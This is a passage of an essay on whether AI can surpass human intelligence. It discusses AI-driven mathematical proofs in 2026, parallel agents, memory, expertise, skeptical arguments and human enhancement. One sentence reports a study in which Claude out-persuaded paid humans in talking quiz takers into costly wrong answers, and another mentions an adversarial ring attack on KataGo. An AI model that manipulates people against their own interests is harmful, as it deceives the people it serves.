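An agent's hour could also be worth much less. Copies of one model are likely to have similar ideas, so many agents may have tried the same failed approaches. They sent 2.7 million messages, or one for about every 48,000 tokens they wrote, so they worked alone most of the time and often may not have known what the others had tried. A hundred mathematicians working together for four and a half years would probably repeat less of each other's work.

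The figure of 440 years also leaves out a lot of human work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had learned to build a flow from infinitely many well-behaved layers that together blow up. The layers' combined force was too rough to count for the prize problem, and the remaining step was to make it smooth.

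OpenAI's staff also directed the run. They began with all the open Millennium Prize problems and some easier ones. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction in about 50 hours, the staff moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group of agents and pass them on.

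The credit is still in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related problems with several companies' models, including OpenAI's. OpenAI began its run after hearing a rumor that it later connected to their work. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents had benefited from that work. OpenAI replied that neither had seen the work before it was released, but it could not rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. If so, some of Buckmaster and Alpöge's effort belongs in the total too. The rumor was also useful, because it suggested that problems of this kind could now be solved.

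### How far speed and numbers could go

Thirty words a second is about fifteen times as fast as the typist. With that speedup, Bostrom's imagined copy of a brain would need more than four months of continuous work to write the doctoral thesis that it writes in an afternoon at ten thousand times human speed. Writing speed is a crude measure of thinking speed, but the speedup seen so far for one agent is much closer to ten than to ten thousand.

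Numbers are easier to increase. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", which works out at a few dollars for each agent-hour. Someone with ten times the budget and enough chips could run 100,000 agents. Whether they would finish ten times sooner is another matter, because some steps have to wait for others. If a fraction *s* of the work must happen in sequence, *n* agents can speed up the whole by a factor of at most

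$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/n}$$

If a tenth of the work is sequential, this factor never reaches 10, however many agents there are. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) uses the same arithmetic to argue that a single slow component can hold back an entire process. Nobody has published what fraction of the Navier–Stokes run was sequential. The run shows that 10,000 agents can be organized well enough to solve one very hard problem, but not what a million would do.

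### What copies can share

A computer can copy a trained model without error because the model is a file of numbers, but nobody can copy a mathematician, who takes about 25 years to raise and educate.

Copies can also learn together during training. Typically, many groups of chips each hold the same model and process different text. If the text on group *i* calls for a change *g*ᵢ to the model's numbers, every copy makes the average change

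$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

so each copy learns from text that only the others processed. People can't do anything like this. A student who reads half of a library and a friend who reads the other half still have to explain to each other what they learned.

Once a model is at work, it shares what it learns in a much more ordinary way. OpenAI's agents passed their discoveries to each other as text, as people do. The one exception was when a further trained version of the model became available during the run. OpenAI moved its agents to that version, so they all gained at once whatever it had learned.

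By extrapolation, copies of an AI model working in a thousand laboratories could merge their experience every night. This would require models that keep learning as they work, and GPT-5 scored zero on that ability in Hendrycks and colleagues' test. It would also require a way to merge conflicting lessons.

Even limited sharing of information helps people. In Tetlock's forecasting tournament, which Kaj Sotala discusses in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, forecasters in teams beat individuals with comparable training by 0.05 to 0.10 points in the first year, on a scale where lower scores are better. Sotala suspects the gain would have been larger if team members hadn't all had to read much of the same material and share their findings at the speed of reading and writing.

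Exact copies share the same weaknesses, though. Ten thousand copies of the Go program KataGo would all lose to the same attack involving a ring of stones, whereas human players would at least make different mistakes.

### Memory and breadth

People can keep about four items in mind at once, which limits how they imagine the future. The psychologist Gary Klein found that people's mental simulations tend to involve no more than about three causes and six steps. In one of Klein's cases, a professor used inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to predict what would happen when Poland moved to a market economy. The professor did fairly well, but expected unemployment to rise faster than it did because he or she overestimated how ruthlessly the government would close unproductive factories. Less expert people could name only two causes and couldn't build a simulation.

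By 2025 several commercial models could take in about a million tokens at once, or some 750,000 words, which is longer than *War and Peace*. This gives them an advantage over people, but they must still work out how the parts of a text affect one another. Three causes can interact in 3 pairs, and thirty can interact in 435. Sotala expected machines to build much larger simulations than people can, and pointed out that ordinary computer models already handle thousands of variables. Such models lack the professor's ability to choose the three that matter. He also warned that working memory isn't like computer memory. People's working memory may differ partly because some are better at ignoring what is irrelevant, and adding memory chips wouldn't improve that.

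Existing systems show breadth of knowledge more clearly than any other such ability. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes results on packing spheres, error-correcting codes, group theory and quantum games. No mathematician is a leading expert in all of these. A system that knows them all can also use a tool from one field on a problem in another. For example, one of the manuscripts OpenAI released in October is about whether knowing that a number has an even or odd number of prime factors helps to predict the same thing about a nearby number. It uses a 2009 theorem about the limits of simple circuits.

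In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and that people substantially improved on its result within weeks. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads this work at OpenAI, told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". In the same article, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggested that people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. So the model may have had an advantage because it looked for a counterexample, as well as because of its knowledge.

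### The Unique Games proof

Evidence about new concepts is harder to find, and the best candidate is OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns problems like setting a large number of dials, each with the same number of positions, to satisfy rules such as "dial 7 is three positions ahead of dial 2". Once one dial is set, the rules determine every dial connected to it. If some setting satisfies all the rules, a program can therefore find one quickly by trying each position of one dial and following the rules from there.

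This method fails if a few of the rules are wrong, because one bad rule can make you set every later dial wrongly. Suppose one list of rules has a setting of the dials that satisfies 99 percent of them, and another has no setting that satisfies more than 1 percent. The conjecture implies that, when the dials have enough positions, telling these two kinds of list apart is as hard as the hardest problems in NP.

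Proofs in this area usually encode the position of a dial as a much longer string of bits, so that a few random checks can distinguish a genuine encoding from a fake. The best-known encoding, the long code, records the answer to every yes-or-no question about the position, so a dial with ten positions needs 2^10, or 1,024, bits.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked toward a proof for many years. She sent her first impressions to her husband, Aaronson, who published them. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", which disturbs some of the bits and checks whether the answer survives. She called the code "alien craziness", and it was neither the long code nor a known shorter one.

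Her judgment is valuable because she knew the existing methods well, but she made it within a day of the release, about a paper she found almost unreadable. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) looks more systematically at 38 of the 372 groups of results in the release, and it also grades the central device of this proof as new. The device decodes a much larger hidden alphabet and adds noise that rarely changes an honest answer but exposes a wide class of dishonest ones. It then connects to a theorem that people had already proved. Xie used Claude to compare the results with earlier work, so the grades are provisional, and "new" means that the search found no precedent for the device, even if its parts were familiar.

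People were also close to similar results. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer of MIT heard rumors of OpenAI's proof on 11 September. Three days later, he and two doctoral students posted their own 95-page proof of a weaker statement. According to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), they had also constructed a new code, after Minzer spent seven years on related problems. Moshkovitz still thinks there may be a more natural proof that uses a different code.

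The Unique Games proof is therefore good evidence that a machine can invent a device that experts hadn't thought of. It is weaker evidence that a machine can form concepts beyond human reach, since the device solves a human problem and people were inventing similar ones. Xie found no new foundational theory, conjecture, or kind of object that might reorganize a field in the 38 groups, partly because OpenAI had asked its model to solve problems rather than pose them.

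Few people would pass this test either. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Gasarch, 2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch joked that AI merely combines known ideas and writes them up badly, implying that most mathematicians do the same. A fairer test is whether anyone can use a machine's technique on a different problem. Xie reports taking a lemma about three-layer circuits from another manuscript and using it to prove a limit for circuits with any fixed number of layers.

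### Einstein near the left of the line

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, drew a diagram in *My Childhood Role Model* (Yudkowsky, 2008) to illustrate how far intelligence might extend beyond the human range. People usually picture intelligence as a line from a village idiot to Einstein. Yudkowsky's longer line starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, followed by the village idiot and Einstein almost on top of each other. Both are still near the left, and the line continues far to the right.

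Einstein and the village idiot are put so close together on the line because all people have nearly the same brain. Healthy people's brains differ little from one another compared with how much they differ from a chimpanzee's. But the line has no units. Einstein belongs next to the village idiot if distance means difference in brain design, but he could be much further right if it means difference in what a mind can produce, because a village of dull people would not have found general relativity in any number of years. The human range may also look narrower than it is to people who write about AI. A LessWrong forum discussion, *why do people think humans are stupid*, includes the point that university graduates hardly ever spend time with people at the low end of the range.

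Machines have now crossed parts of this line, and the distances vary by subject. Chess programs took about half a century to progress from the level of weak players to that of the champion. In mathematics, GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023, earned only 4 of 10 points on Hendrycks and colleagues' later test, and the Navier–Stokes proof came about three and a half years after GPT-4's release. Yudkowsky's diagram therefore describes recent mathematics quite well and chess badly. He did not base the long stretch to the right on measurements.

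*How Smart Are Humans?* suggests that people may be only somewhat more intelligent than other primates, and that most of the difference in what they have achieved came from language, which allowed knowledge to build up. A species can gain language only once, and machines that learned from human text already have that gain, so on this view they might become geniuses but not go far beyond that. This is plausible, but language may not be the only step of its kind. It lets people pass on only a small part of what they know, slowly and with errors. Machines that could merge everything their copies learned might gain about as much as humans did from language.

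### Sotala's argument from expertise

Sotala avoids the problem of units by asking what human experts do and whether a machine could do more of it. Drawing on decades of research, he answers that experts recognize patterns and, when a situation is unfamiliar, run mental simulations. A firefighter who sees a familiar kind of fire knows at once what to watch for and what to do. In an unfamiliar rescue, the firefighter might imagine attaching a harness in several places and reject those that would injure the victim.

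He argues that simulations could improve a lot, because small improvements already seem to matter. Tetlock's superforecasters did far better than the other participants, though they probably didn't consider vastly more factors, since many spent only a few hours a day on numerous questions. They distinguished between chances of 3 and 4 percent, and their forecasts became less accurate when researchers rounded them to the nearest 5 percent. A machine that weighed more factors, wrote down how they interact and corrected its model after each mistake might do better still.

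Machines can also find patterns that people would never look for. Sotala gives the example of a 2013 study of Facebook users, which found that men who liked a page called "Being Confused After Waking Up From Naps" were more likely to be heterosexual. By 2015, a program that used people's likes could judge their personalities slightly better than their friends could. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had the right theory and measurements, so a better predictor might be able to forecast things that human experts can't.

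The results of 2026 fit this analysis fairly well. In 2016, Sotala thought that a system combining formal proof with a learned sense of which steps are worth taking might become superhuman at mathematics, and something close to that has happened. In forecasting, the best bots have caught up with professionals but not clearly passed them. Expertise also depends on feedback, which would explain why machines have advanced fastest where they can check their answers. It would also explain why Epoch AI still found them reusing existing ideas and missing the important findings in Epoch's own research.

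### Reasons to expect less

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objects to ranking minds on a single scale. He thinks intelligence has many dimensions, so it makes no sense to call one mind smarter than another overall. He wants the way people picture minds to change as the picture of species did. People once arranged species on a ladder with humans at the top, but biologists now draw them as branches from a common ancestor, with none above the rest.

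The uneven abilities of current AI systems support Kelly's view that no single number captures the gap between human intelligence and something beyond it. But one mind can still be ahead on every dimension. A decathlete can beat an untrained person in all ten events, and no one has to decide how many meters of javelin are worth a second in the sprint. Bostrom defines superintelligence in this way, as an intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains.

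Thorstad doubts that AI systems will improve themselves so quickly that they soon become many times more intelligent than people, though he doesn't argue that greater-than-human intelligence is impossible. His main reason is that good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. American regulators approved over 40 drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Chips kept improving on schedule from 1971 to 2014 only because companies increased their research enough to offset an eighteenfold fall in its productivity.

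A small decline adds up. Suppose an AI system makes itself 10 percent better, and every later improvement is also 10 percent. After 100 rounds it is nearly 14,000 times better. If each improvement is only nine-tenths as large as the one before (10 percent, then 9, then 8.1), the total gain is

$$\prod_{k=0}^{\infty}\left(1 + 0.1 \times 0.9^{k}\right) \approx 2.65$$

and the system never becomes even three times as good as it was at the start. The dispute is largely over which of these two cases is closer to the truth.

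The progress of 2026 doesn't necessarily contradict Thorstad's claim, which is about results for a given amount of effort. Aaronson wrote in November that long-standing open problems were "dropping like flies", but the effort has grown enormously too. Even so, more than 90 percent of the problems that OpenAI gave its model before the October release remained unsolved. Thorstad writes that the difficulty lies in the problems and not in whoever works on them. That is only partly true, since some problems that people had tried for decades turned out to be easy for a machine. Machines may have reached a new set of problems that are easy for them, which they will exhaust in turn. To find out, someone would have to track how much effort each new result takes for several years.

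Thorstad's argument from performance is weaker. He notes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in measures such as chess ratings. But chess ratings are logarithmic, so a linear gain in rating means exponential growth in the odds of beating a given opponent. He also wrote that nobody had supplied a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. METR's time horizons, a measure of task length published a year later, have doubled every few months, although he could reasonably reply that task length doesn't measure intelligence.

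The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people already perform close to the limit of what is possible on many important tasks. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that there are few real-world tasks on which machines could outperform people by as much as they do in chess. It predicts that machines will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

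Their prediction about forecasting has held so far, but only just, since professionals and bots tied this summer. On persuasion, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues reported in 2025 that Claude was better than paid human persuaders at talking quiz takers into wrong answers that cost them money. The human persuaders had no special training, so this isn't a direct test either.

Mathematics is a clear exception to their general view, since machines in 2026 solved some problems that trained people had worked on for decades. It also gives their view some support. People had already lowered the exponent for multiplying matrices from 3 to about 2.37, and machines then lowered it to 9/4, a smaller improvement. Machines can be far better than people at finding an answer even when the answer is only a small improvement.

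### Improving people instead

Biology offers another way past the human range, but a slow one. Parents who use in vitro fertilization can choose among embryos by their genes. If *n* is the number of embryos, the expected gain in IQ is

$$\text{gain} = i_n \times \sigma \times r$$

where *i*ₙ is how far the best of *n* random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations, σ is the spread in genetic potential among siblings, and *r* is how well a genetic test predicts that potential. With ten embryos *i*ₙ is 1.54. Carl Shulman and Bostrom used a spread of 7.5 points in 2014, so a perfect test would gain 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. Real tests are much less accurate. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the gain would be about 2.5 points.

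Neither figure takes anyone beyond the human range. Shulman and Bostrom also considered repeating the selection over many generations of embryos in a laboratory. This could in theory add far more, but nobody can do it with human cells yet, and the resulting children would still need about twenty years to grow up.

Brain–computer interfaces have so far restored lost abilities and not created new ones. In 2023 Frank Willett and colleagues described an implant for a woman who could no longer speak clearly. It let her communicate at 62 words a minute, a record at the time, compared with about 160 in normal speech. If the brain's slow pace is the bottleneck, as Zheng and Meister argue, a faster connection won't help a healthy person much.

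### What researchers expected

In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. But when Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the 50% date was 2116. This gap suggests that many respondents didn't have a settled view.

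In the 2022 survey, the median researcher also gave a 10 percent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of that point, and a 60 percent chance within thirty years. "Vastly better" included being vastly cheaper, so we can't tell from the answers how many researchers expected a higher quality of thought.

In 2023, the researchers gave AI even odds of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, and it did so in less than three. They were experts in AI, not mathematics, and one early success doesn't mean that their other predicted dates are too late. Still, people who follow the field closely have also had trouble keeping up. The evening before Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, someone at a dinner asked whether an AI was still several years away from proving it. Aaronson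 (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls replying that nobody should be sure of such things anymore.
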